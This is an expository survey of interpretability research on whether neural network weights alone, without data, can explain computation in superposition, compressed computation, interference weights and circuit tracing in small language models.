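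Each neuron's trained weights took roughly two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of features a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. The next layer adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If at most one of the features is present, these contributions cancel. If both are present, the neurons with two positive weights respond strongly, and the others receive negative inputs, which the ReLU sets to zero. The next layer's output therefore represents a AND b.

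Since the positive and negative weights nearly balance, the other features present add noise to a reading instead of pushing it steadily upwards as they do in the worked example. Newgas estimates that the typical error is proportional to s/√n. By this estimate, the dense circuit is more accurate than the sparse design as long as s grows more slowly than √n/(log m)². The derivation relies on approximations that Newgas doesn't prove rigorously. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours circuits spread over many neurons. The trained networks kept the dense circuit even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

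The circuit depended on the sparsity of the training inputs. Once about ten features were present per input, training began to produce other solutions, especially in networks with 100 neurons or fewer. One of them outputs about 0.4·(a + b) for each pair, which is 0.8 if both features are present and 0.4 if only one is. In another case, with 50 features present, the group of neurons with two negative weights was missing. Someone who saw only the weights could notice this difference and infer something about how many features were present in training.

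Trained networks sometimes match theory. Shi and colleagues report that Adler and others later trained two-layer networks on selected pairs of features and, from the signs of the learned weights, identified a mechanism that Adler and Shavit had proposed. In this mechanism, a network routes the inputs of each AND to a set of neurons associated with that output. A low loss alone is not enough to determine which mechanism a network has learned, or whether it computes the intended functions at all. This became an issue for a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

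It is also hard to tell which of the ANDs computed by a trained layer the network uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that, on sparse inputs, every AND can be approximated by a suitable weighted sum of the outputs of a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Newgas found something similar when training only the second layer and leaving the first at its random starting values, though the loss was worse by a constant factor. Finding AND(a, b) with a probe (a simple classifier that reads a feature from activations) therefore does not show that the network uses it. Weights have an advantage over activations here, because the weights of later layers specify the sums that the network actually takes.

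### A guarantee without data

The worked example seems to support the argument against explaining networks without data. But it also allows the best reply to that argument, which is to prove from the weights under what conditions the description "this network computes ANDs" holds.

For the network in the example, the proof is short. Take the group of neurons that read both a and b, and for each third feature c, find the share of the group that also reads c. Let ρ be the largest such share over all choices of a, b and c. This requires only counting which weights are 1, without running the network. If a or b is present, each other present feature raises the group's average by its share, which is at most ρ. If neither is present, a neuron's output is one less than the number of present features it reads, so the first of them contributes nothing and the remaining s − 1 raise the average by at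 most ρ each. Therefore

0 ≤ average − AND(a, b) ≤ (s − 1)ρ

on every input with at most s features present. As long as (s − 1)ρ is below 0.5, the next layer treats every AND correctly.

The bound specifies which inputs the description is valid for. These include combinations of features that appear in no dataset, which tests on sampled inputs cannot cover. The theorem also remains true if the inputs change, although it doesn't apply to inputs with 40 features present. Similarly, a bridge's weight limit is useful even if the engineer who calculated it knew nothing about the traffic.

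On this view, the argument is mistaken because an explanation doesn't have to predict how often its conditions hold. This reply works for the hand-built network, but it has a drawback even there.

The guarantee is cautious because it has to hold for the worst combination of a pair and a third feature. An average third feature has a share of about 0.05, but there are about 500 million such combinations, and the largest share in a random network of this size is likely to be between 0.2 and 0.25. The proof then covers inputs with up to three features present, whereas the typical pair works until about eleven features are present. Between these two limits, some ANDs fail when certain other features are present. The weights determine which combinations cause these failures, but co-occurrence statistics are needed to tell whether those combinations ever arise.

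A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the list of features is already known. In the example, each feature has its own input, so the features are easy to identify. Inside a real network, features usually arrive in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle that case by multiplying two matrices, one that reads the features from the activations and one that distributes them over the neurons. The finished network contains only the product, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Someone who did not build the network would have to find the features before stating the theorem.

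What "at most three features present" means also depends on how the features are listed. A blue square counts as two features if the list separates colour from shape, and as one if it doesn't. Hänni and colleagues add that real features may take more than two values, and that researchers don't yet know whether a large fraction of them are sparse. Proving a useful bound is even harder for a trained network, whose weights nobody designed.

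Even with the right features and a proven bound, the weights do not show how many of the inputs in use meet the condition. In the two datasets with equal sparsity, every input meets it in one, but no nonempty input does in the other. Finding that number requires data or knowledge of where the network will run.

A user may be able to check the sparsity condition one input at a time, without knowing any statistics about the inputs. Hänni and colleagues observe that if s features are present and their directions are nearly at right angles, the activation vector has a length of about √s. Other content can make the vector longer, so a short vector suggests that few features are present, but a long one does not prove that many are. The check depends on the overlaps between directions being small compared with the number of features present. It would fail for the three directions 120 degrees apart,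 where all three features together give a vector of length zero.

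## The toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a small network to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its loss was lower than it would have been if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to have learned computation in superposition. Later work traced the low loss to a different cause.

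### Why the loss looked like evidence

Braun and colleagues used a toy network to test attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a network's weights into simple parts. The network has 100 inputs, one for each feature. A feature is absent 99% of the time and otherwise has a random strength between −1 and 1. The correct output (the label) for feature i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the feature's strength, and the loss is the mean squared error.

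The network writes the features into a residual stream, a list of 1,000 numbers that runs past the neurons to the output. Braun and colleagues gave each feature its own random direction of length one in this stream and kept these directions fixed during training. The 50 neurons read from the stream and add their results to it. The network then reads each output along the direction of the matching input. Even without the neurons, output i would be close to xᵢ, so the neurons seem to need to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

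A simple solution is to give 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignore the others. An ignored feature is positive half the time it is active, so its average squared error when active is

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6.

Averaged over all 100 features, half of which have no error, this gives a baseline of 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06. It also treated all features similarly. When one feature had strength 1 and the rest were absent, the matching output was about 1.6 instead of the correct 2. Each function relied on several neurons, each of which also contributed to other functions.

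This looked like computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than true computation in superposition would. They could not confirm this, and called the phenomenon "compressed computation" to distinguish it.

### A second task hidden in the labels

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, worked out what the neurons had to learn. Let eᵢ be the direction of feature i in the residual stream, and let nᵢ be what the neurons contribute to output i. The network's output is then

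xᵢ + the sum, over all other features j, of ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ xⱼ + nᵢ.

For this to equal xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), the neurons must supply

nᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) − the sum, over all other features j, of ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ xⱼ.

The neurons' target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps between the features' directions, with their signs reversed. A 1,000-dimensional space has room for 100 directions at right angles, but random directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03. The neurons therefore also have to cancel the interference these overlaps cause in the residual stream.

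The baseline of 0.0833 does not account for this second task. With overlaps of that size, a network that computed 50 ReLUs perfectly but did not correct for the mixing would have a loss of about 0.116. The trained network's loss of 0.06 was for both tasks combined, so it did not measure how well the network computed the ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues separated the two tasks by training a plain layer of 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx. This is mathematically equivalent to the original setup, but it let them choose M freely. When they took M from the random directions, they reproduced the original results. A random symmetric matrix gave almost the same loss, and a fully random one behaved similarly. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs, although a network that computes in superposition should still beat it.

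They also varied the typical size of M's entries from 0 to 0.08. As the mixing grew, the loss fell to a minimum near 0.03 and then rose. To test whether mixing only helps training find a good solution that then works without it, they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the baseline.

The extra task may lower the loss partly because ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the linear part of the target is x/2 + Mx. Mx adds to x/2 for some combinations of features (the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues) and cancels part of it for others (those with negative eigenvalues). A network with too few neurons for everything can use them where the two terms reinforce each other and lose little where they cancel. If M is zero, no combination matters more than any other, and if M is very large, the cancellation overshoots and there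 is more to learn everywhere.

The trained weights fit this account. The neurons' input and output directions lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. Multiplying the input and output weights together, without the ReLU, gives a matrix that preserves about 50 directions well and strongly weakens the rest. The entries of this matrix also correlate with those of M.

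Bhagat and colleagues then built weights without training by factorizing M into two smaller matrices, one with no negative entries. These weights beat the baseline for a range of mixing sizes, but they had higher loss and were less sparse than the trained network's, so the mechanism is only partly understood. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars. The central result is better supported, because later work with ten training runs also found that networks trained on squared error without mixing compute only half the functions.

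Bhagat and colleagues also addressed the doubt about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. When Bhagat and colleagues tested networks across a range of sparsities, they found two kinds of solution:

- Networks trained with each feature active on up to about 5% of inputs spread their neurons over all features. They did well on sparse inputs and worse on dense ones.
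- Networks trained with each feature active on 20% of inputs or more computed about half the functions with one neuron each. For the other half they produced a roughly constant offset, which helps only when many features are active.

The original network is of the sparse kind. Its accuracy depends on sparsity, as it would if the network computed in superposition, so this test would not have exposed the mistake.

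### Training with the fourth power of the error

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network to minimize the average fourth power of the error (L⁴) instead of the average square (L²). Stefan Heimersheim is also an author of the two earlier papers. The new network has no residual stream running past its neurons, so the target is exactly ReLU(x). Each feature is active on 2% of inputs.

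Fourth powers penalize a few large errors much more than many small ones. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.25 respectively. Ignoring half the features produces large errors, so a fourth-power loss penalizes this heavily.

With squared error, training again led to the solution that ignores half the features. With fourth-power error, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the five exponents tried from 2.5 to 8. The fourth-power loss from computing only half the functions was 28 times the trained network's. Adding the best constant offset for the ignored features reduced this only to 26 times.

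Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does this. Each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it activates with weights of about 0.34, while its weights to all other neurons are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights are close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, which is the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them.

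To test whether the codeword identifies the feature, they took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was then the largest.

Given the codewords, three numbers describe the weights quite well: one for connections inside a codeword, one for connections outside it, and one for the scale of the output weights. A network built from this description has 1.13 times the trained network's loss. Replacing the learned codewords with designed ones that overlap as little as possible lowers this to 1.12 times. So the exact assignment of neurons to features matters little as long as the overlaps are small.

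The remaining gap comes from details of the weights that the three numbers leave out. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller input weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation inside codewords. But the best weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to equally many codewords, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't know why. They also don't fully understand how the output weights differ from a pseudoinverse. Letting only one set of weights vary freely brings the loss to 1.05 or 1.06 times the trained network's, and closing the gap requires freeing both.

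The "likely" in the paper's title is appropriate. The codewords resemble the sparse random connections that Hänni and colleagues used for ANDs, but Shi and colleagues point out that the guarantee proved for that construction doesn't carry over. The trained network computes continuous functions, and its outputs for positive inputs are only about 0.81 times what they should be. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain the shortfall as a response to interference, since smaller outputs also leak less into the outputs of inactive features. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a 2026 post by Gibson, provides some independent support by describing a small network, trained on a different task, that also seems to assign sparse binary codes to its inputs.

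Whether the network computes all 100 functions also depends on how one measures error. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1. A network that ignores half the features has a squared error of 0 or 1, depending on the feature, so 0.5 on average. In the network with codewords, applying the input weights and then their pseudoinverse is roughly a projection from 100 dimensions onto 50. Before scaling, this gives the right output about half the feature's strength and leaves a total squared error of about 0.25 on the other 99 outputs. Scaling the right output up to 0.81 raises the error on the other outputs to about 0.66.

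By this rough estimate, sharing neurons gives a larger total squared error than ignoring half the features, which would explain why training on squared error does not produce sharing. But the leakage is only about 0.08 per output, and a loss based on the fourth power of the error would barely penalize it. Sharing is better if the goal is to get every function approximately right.

### Could the weights alone have revealed the mistake?

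The correction by Bhagat and colleagues combined several kinds of information.

| Step | What it required |
|---|---|
| Finding the overlaps that make up M | Weights |
| Showing that the neurons' target is ReLU(x) + Mx | Weights and labels |
| Calculating the baseline of 0.0833 | Labels and the distribution of feature strengths |
| Varying M, removing it and continuing training without it | New labels, and inputs for training and testing |
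| Comparing the neurons' directions with M | Weights |
| Building weights from M and testing them | Weights to build them, inputs and labels to test them |

An analyst with only the weights could have found the most important clue, that the neurons concentrate on one half of M's eigenvectors and partly cancel the interference in the residual stream. The features' directions in the stream are fixed weights, so the analyst could have computed M from them without data and compared it with the neurons' weights.

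The analyst could not have concluded from the weights that the low loss depended on M, because calculating the loss requires labels, which the weights don't contain. The weights of one network also don't show what training would have produced with M set to zero, so Bhagat and colleagues had to train other networks to find out.

A defender of weight-only explanation can reply that the mistake was to treat a loss value as evidence of a mechanism. The loss is an average over data, and it seemed impressive only next to a baseline calculated for a different target. On this view, the weights were not the source of the error, and studying them more closely helped correct it. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) similarly treats the dispute as one about how a trained network decodes its features, which is a question about the network's structure.

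This answer is mostly right, but it overstates how informative the weights were. Braun and colleagues had also inspected them. For each feature, they multiplied each neuron's input and output weights and found that every function was spread over several neurons, which fits computation in superposition. The weights also show that the network's response to each of the 100 features is roughly a ReLU at about 60% of the right height. Whether that counts as computing 100 functions depends on which functions someone wanted and how much error they would accept.

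The case gives only limited support to the argument that the weights lack co-occurrence statistics. Bhagat and colleagues found much the same behaviour when exactly one feature was active in every input, so that no two features occurred together. Knowing how often features occur together would therefore not have prevented the mistake. The missing information was the target the neurons were trained to match.

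## Misleading weights in a one-layer language model

Finding the features of a language model is a research problem of its own. An analyst who already knew the direction of every feature could calculate from the weights how strongly each feature acts on every other, and try to read the result as a wiring diagram. Superposition makes this diagram misleading too, since many of its connections exist only because features share dimensions.

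### Why known features still have misleading connections

The connections in such a diagram are virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature or token on another, computed by multiplying the weight matrices between them. If an earlier layer writes feature i to the residual stream along direction dᵢ, and a later layer reads feature j from the stream along direction eⱼ, the virtual weight from i to j is the inner product ⟨dᵢ, eⱼ⟩, which is the same for every input.

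When there are more features than dimensions, these overlaps can't all have the values the task requires. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses features with a matrix W and reads them back with Wᵀ. Multiplying the two matrices gives the virtual weights U = WᵀW, which connect each input feature to each output. Each output should equal the matching input, so the correct weights are 1 from every feature to its own output and 0 everywhere else. The pentagon network instead has weights of 0.31 and −0.81 between different features. These interference weights are irrelevant or harmful to the model's performance.

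Olah and colleagues' main example has 100 features, 20 dimensions and a feature density of 0.02, which means that each feature is active on 2% of inputs. The 10,000 virtual weights in U are all computed from the 2,000 numbers in W. If all 100 feature directions have length one, the diagonal entries of U sum to 100. Because U has rank at most 20, the squares of all its entries must then sum to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100 of this, which leaves at least 400 for interference, spread over the 9,900 connections between different features with a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2. Training can redistribute this interference but can't bring the sum of squares below 400.

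Olah and colleagues discuss two main definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is roughly the value it would have if one could train the virtual weights directly, without forcing them through 20 dimensions. The second is based on how the loss changes when one sets only that virtual weight to zero. The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. The definitions can disagree because direct training might also add useful connections that the compressed network never had. The first definition would count these missing connections as interference, but setting weights to zero could not reveal them.

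Both definitions depend on data, since the ideal weights come from training and the loss is an average over inputs. In the two-feature network, for example, the virtual weight from feature 2 to output 1 is −1. If the features' strengths are independent, setting this weight to zero lowers the expected loss by q/6, where q is again the probability that both features are active, because it removes the error that feature 2 causes in output 1. The weight therefore has no effect on the loss if the features never occur together, and increases it more the more often they do.

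An analyst could tell real weights from interference weights without data if the real ones were larger. In the toy model with 100 features, the real weights stand out well. But *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier study of a one-layer language model, described a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) whose real and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap in a more complicated toy model, where the network must fit a random sparse circuit on 128 features into 16 dimensions.

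They also compared pairs of networks trained from different random starting points. In the simpler model, interference weights were unrelated between the two networks, while the real weights were clearly positive in both. This comparison requires only the networks' weights, but the second network must have been trained on the same kind of data. Interference weights may not be pure noise, since a variant with correlated features gave different weights to pairs that could occur together and pairs that could not.

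Applying either definition to every weight of a large model would take too much computation, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues therefore considered four substitutes that need less computation: the size of a weight, how often it has any effect, and two versions of its average effect. Only size requires no data. The two averages come from earlier work on large language models.

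### How circuit tracing brought data in

Language models usually have an architecture called the transformer, in which attention layers move information between tokens and layers of neurons process it at each token. To obtain virtual weights between features, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced layers of neurons with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider layer that learns to produce nearly the same output as the original while only a few of its units are active at a time, and those units serve as features. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is then

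zᵢ(x) · ⟨dᵢ, eⱼ⟩,

where zᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on input x, and the overlap is the virtual weight.

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted the virtual weights because they don't depend on the input and so describe the model as a whole. An experiment on a single text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames could too, whereas the virtual weights cover both. Training a transcoder requires activations recorded on a large amount of text, so the virtual weights are not entirely data-free, but calculating them from a trained transcoder takes no further data.

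In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied a variant of this method to the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a smaller research model with 18 layers. Their transcoder's features can write to all later layers of neurons, and the versions they trained for Haiku had up to 30 million features. They mostly studied single prompts, drawing graphs of the active features and their effects on one another. Olah and colleagues say the main reason for working prompt by prompt was to avoid interference weights.

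Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights made no obvious sense. For example, one feature in the 18-layer model makes the model more likely to output the name of a game, but many of the features with the strongest connections to it have no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues explain that millions of features share the residual stream, so features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

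Ameisen and colleagues tested how common this is on 1,000 features that are active on addition problems in the 18-layer model. Over about 150 million tokens, they recorded whether the two features joined by each weight were ever active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They treat this result as suggestive rather than conclusive, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which both features are active.

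To filter out interference, they multiplied the virtual weights by statistics of the data. Their expected residual attribution is

ERAᵢⱼ = E[1(aⱼ > 0) · aᵢ] · Vᵢⱼ.

Here Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' activations, and 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 when feature j is active and 0 otherwise. E is the average over a large sample of text. Ameisen and colleagues trace this quantity to Dunefsky and colleagues, who multiplied activation by virtual weight. The quantity here averages that product over inputs.

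Weak activations often have mixed meanings, so a second version gives more weight to cases where the target feature is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution:

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aⱼ · aᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) · Vᵢⱼ.

Both formulas multiply a number from the weights by a co-occurrence statistic, and according to the argument against data-free explanation, the weights do not contain this kind of information. Sorting the game feature's connections by the target-weighted version made them much easier to interpret. Another feature for game names and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out.

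The filtered list is also flawed because many connections with extremely small virtual weights received high scores. The statistics therefore did more than remove interference. If two features are often active together, a large enough statistic will rank their connection higher even when neither feature has much direct effect on the other.

Inhibition is a more basic problem for the formulas. If feature i has a strong negative weight to feature j and always keeps it from becoming active, the two are never active together. Both formulas then give zero, and an analyst who relies on them would discard a connection that works perfectly. Haiku contains a circuit of this general type, in which features for well-known people and things suppress features for "can't answer". The raw virtual weights include important inhibitory connections, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filters based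 on co-occurrence will miss them.

Restricting the range of inputs worked better. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and used this data to choose features, keeping only those active on at least 10 of the additions. They then read the virtual weights between these features, without any co-occurrence factor, and most connections made sense. For example, features that promote answers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

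### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

It is hard to prove that any particular virtual weight in Haiku is interference, because the transcoder may have found the wrong features and measuring every weight's effect on the loss is infeasible. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) therefore trained a language model small enough to study in detail. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and computer code.

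Turner and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then multiplied out the connections among input tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. A model built from these weights gives exactly the same outputs as the original if one adds back the transcoder's small error.

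Some of the virtual weights connect input tokens directly to logits. These are the fairest test of interpreting weights without data, because calculating them requires only the model's own matrices and no transcoder. There is also no doubt about what the features at either end mean, since each corresponds to a token in the vocabulary.

In one example, Turner and colleagues analyse the word ACETYLCHOLINE, from a paper title in capital letters. The model has read as far as the token "IN" and has to predict the final "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set.

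The model can still predict well because it adds up several contributions. The direct path, which combines the current token with its position, gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the neurons to "ATION". All three tokens are wrong, but each path also gives "E" a fairly high score, so "E" gets a high total. A single virtual weight may therefore be a poor guide to the prediction, even in a one-layer model.

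Turner and colleagues measure each virtual weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether or not the change improves its predictions. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they set the weight to zero, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness.

The general formula for effectiveness is

½ E[Varₚ(a)],

where a is the list of changes that the weight causes in the logits, and Varₚ is the variance of those changes under the model's output probabilities p. This approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of token j, the formula becomes

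½ w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)].

Here s is the activation of the source, which for an input token is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. The average does not contain w, so effectiveness is also a number from the weights multiplied by a statistic from the data. Turner and colleagues estimated it on about 537 million tokens from the training corpus. A large weight can have almost no effect if the model gives token j a probability near zero whenever the source is present.

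Effectiveness is similar to the expected attributions used in circuit tracing, but it measures the effect on the final output instead of on the next feature. It also treats inhibition better. For weights that lead to a feature, Turner and colleagues recalculate the feature's activation without the weight, so a connection that keeps a feature switched off can still count.

For a direct weight to a logit, helpfulness also has an exact formula:

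E[ log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is the correct next token) ].

If w is positive, the logarithm is negative whenever the source is present, and it measures the improvement from no longer giving token j extra probability. The other term measures how much removing the weight worsens the prediction when j is correct. Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this second term is always zero there, and the weight can only make predictions worse.

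Whether a weight helps or harms the model depends on the data. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of token j, and the model gives j a probability of 0.001 with the weight in place. Removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.0009 nats when j is wrong and raises it by nearly 2 nats when j is right. The weight therefore helps only if j follows the source token more than about once in 2,300 occurrences. An analyst can't tell whether j follows that often from the weight's value alone.

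The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. The most effective weights all led to upper-case continuations, which suit the capitalised text where "IN" tends to appear.

Someone who knows English might suspect the connection to "utions" without any statistics, because lower-case letters rarely follow upper-case ones inside a word. But this is already knowledge about the inputs, and common sense can also be wrong. Another feature of the same model is strongly active on newlines in computer code and weakly active on certain other whitespace tokens. Its strongest negative weights come from those same whitespace tokens. These weights are among the most helpful, even though they look like a mistake.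 The feature gets its main input through attention to the surrounding code, and the negative weights mostly keep it from responding to whitespace other than newlines.

In this example, the feature's largest positive weights are misleading. They come from positions in the text, but positions also affect the feature through attention, and the variation in these two contributions cancels almost perfectly, leaving a roughly constant total. An analyst who ranked the direct weights by size would conclude that the feature responds to a token's position, when it actually responds to the token itself and the code around it.

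### Pruning by size and by effectiveness

Turner and colleagues also tested their measure on the whole model. They removed virtual weights in order from least to most effective and measured the loss on text held back from training.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | about 99 million | 0.011 |
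| 85% | about 50 million | 0.070 |

The unpruned model's loss is 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability. Removing 85% of the virtual weights therefore eliminates about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, badly damaged performance.

Turner and colleagues repeated the procedure with the weights ordered by raw magnitude. This ordering did far worse at every level of pruning. It also did worse within each family of weights, except for negative weights from features to logits.

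Both procedures start from the same virtual weights and are tested on the same text, but magnitude uses only the weights, while effectiveness also uses statistics from half a billion tokens. Magnitude, the data-free criterion, performed clearly worse. It hardly separates weights that have very different effects on the output. Among the direct weights from "IN", the median size is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the largest.

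However, magnitude is about the simplest criterion an analyst could derive from weights. A better one might account for how different paths offset each other, or for which connections recur in a second trained network. The result is evidence against relying on the largest weights, but it doesn't show how well a more careful weight-only method could do.

The test also favours effectiveness in one respect. It measures loss on text from the same source as the statistics, so a method scores well by keeping what matters on that text. A model pruned this way could do worse on unusual inputs, which the experiment does not test.

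An analyst without the training corpus might have the model generate text and calculate effectiveness on that. This would remove the need for a dataset, but the analyst would still have to run the model and record its activations, so the explanation would not be data-free.

### Interference as part of the function

The weights that this filtering discards are still part of the function the model computes. The direct path raises the score of "utions" every time "IN" occurs, including in ACETYLCHOLINE. The prediction stays sensible because other paths outweigh this increase. If an unusual input weakened those paths, "utions" could become a likely continuation, and a description without the weight would not predict it.

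Developers also cannot simply delete the unwanted connection from the original model. Turner and colleagues point out that removing a virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. Each virtual weight is a product of shared matrices, so changing them enough to remove this connection would change others as well.

Olah and colleagues mention, but don't test, a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network fail. If it is correct, filtering by ordinary data is risky, because it removes connections that rarely matter on ordinary text, and an attacker would look for text that makes them matter. The raw weights would still contain these connections, but the analyst would have to find the dangerous ones among millions of harmless ones.

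Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that analysts can mostly ignore interference weights when they study alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intend. But they are not fully convinced, and they say the claim needs serious scrutiny. The case for keeping all the weights is stronger when the goal is robustness against attacks. A failure that occurs once in a billion tokens barely affects an average over normal text, even if an attacker can trigger it at will.

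### When the largest weights are useful

Unlike those in the "IN" example, some large weights are easy to read and do what they appear to do. Turner and colleagues describe a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

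Dunefsky and colleagues found similar cases in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. For each transcoder feature, they calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary directly activates it. For one feature, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

They also studied how the model continues a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The strongest raw virtual weights through one attention head, which don't depend on the input, led back to features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens, the right kind of input for this task. This was somewhat unexpected, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

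In another set of experiments, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. They could use virtual weights and activations on prompts whose words were hidden. For one feature, they traced connections from an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that most strongly activated the feature confirmed the guess. Activations on real prompts guided the search, so the explanation was not data-free, but much of the interpretation came from the virtual weights.

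A feature's largest weights can also share a coherent theme without being useful. Another feature in the model of Turner and colleagues responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, but these connections are ineffective and harmful. An analyst who saw only these weights might think that the feature is for Arabic.

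### Why the data did not make the model readable

Filtering by effectiveness removed many irrelevant weights, but the resulting model was still too complex to read. After removing 85% of the virtual weights, Turner and colleagues still had about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Effectiveness also didn't cleanly separate real weights from interference. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, and those in between were a mix of helpful and harmful.

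To see whether a better criterion could remove many more weights, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of them lowered the loss, and about 13% had no effect. Many of the measured effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent of all weights were still helpful according to a statistical test. The model has 331 million virtual weights, so tens of millions of them are useful.

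Harmful weights account for only a small part of the difficulty. In the same sample, the total benefit from helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from harmful ones. Deleting every harmful weight would improve the loss somewhat but still leave a very large number of connections that each help a little.

An analyst who accepts some loss of accuracy can keep fewer weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total benefit, while 13.6% are needed for 99%. The smaller set would still have about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates add up the benefits of individual weights, but removing many weights together may have a different effect. Finding the right 2.43% would also require measuring how much each virtual weight helps, which takes a lot of computation even in this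 tiny model.

Turner and colleagues blame the remaining density on the basis, the set of items between which they calculated the weights. The same model can have many important connections in one basis and few in another. Tokens and transcoder features may be a poor basis if the model's computation is simpler in terms of, say, languages and parts of speech. A single connection between two groups of tokens might then replace thousands of connections between individual tokens. The researchers suspect that no method of ranking weights in the present basis will do much better, but they have not yet found a better basis.

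If they are right, more data or fuller access to the weights would not remove the main obstacle to a readable explanation. Turner and colleagues had the full training corpus, all the weights and an exact measure of usefulness for some of them. They used the data to show that the connection from "IN" to "utions" is interference, which they could not have shown from the weight alone. They still did not learn from the data how to group the millions of useful connections into a mechanism a person could follow.

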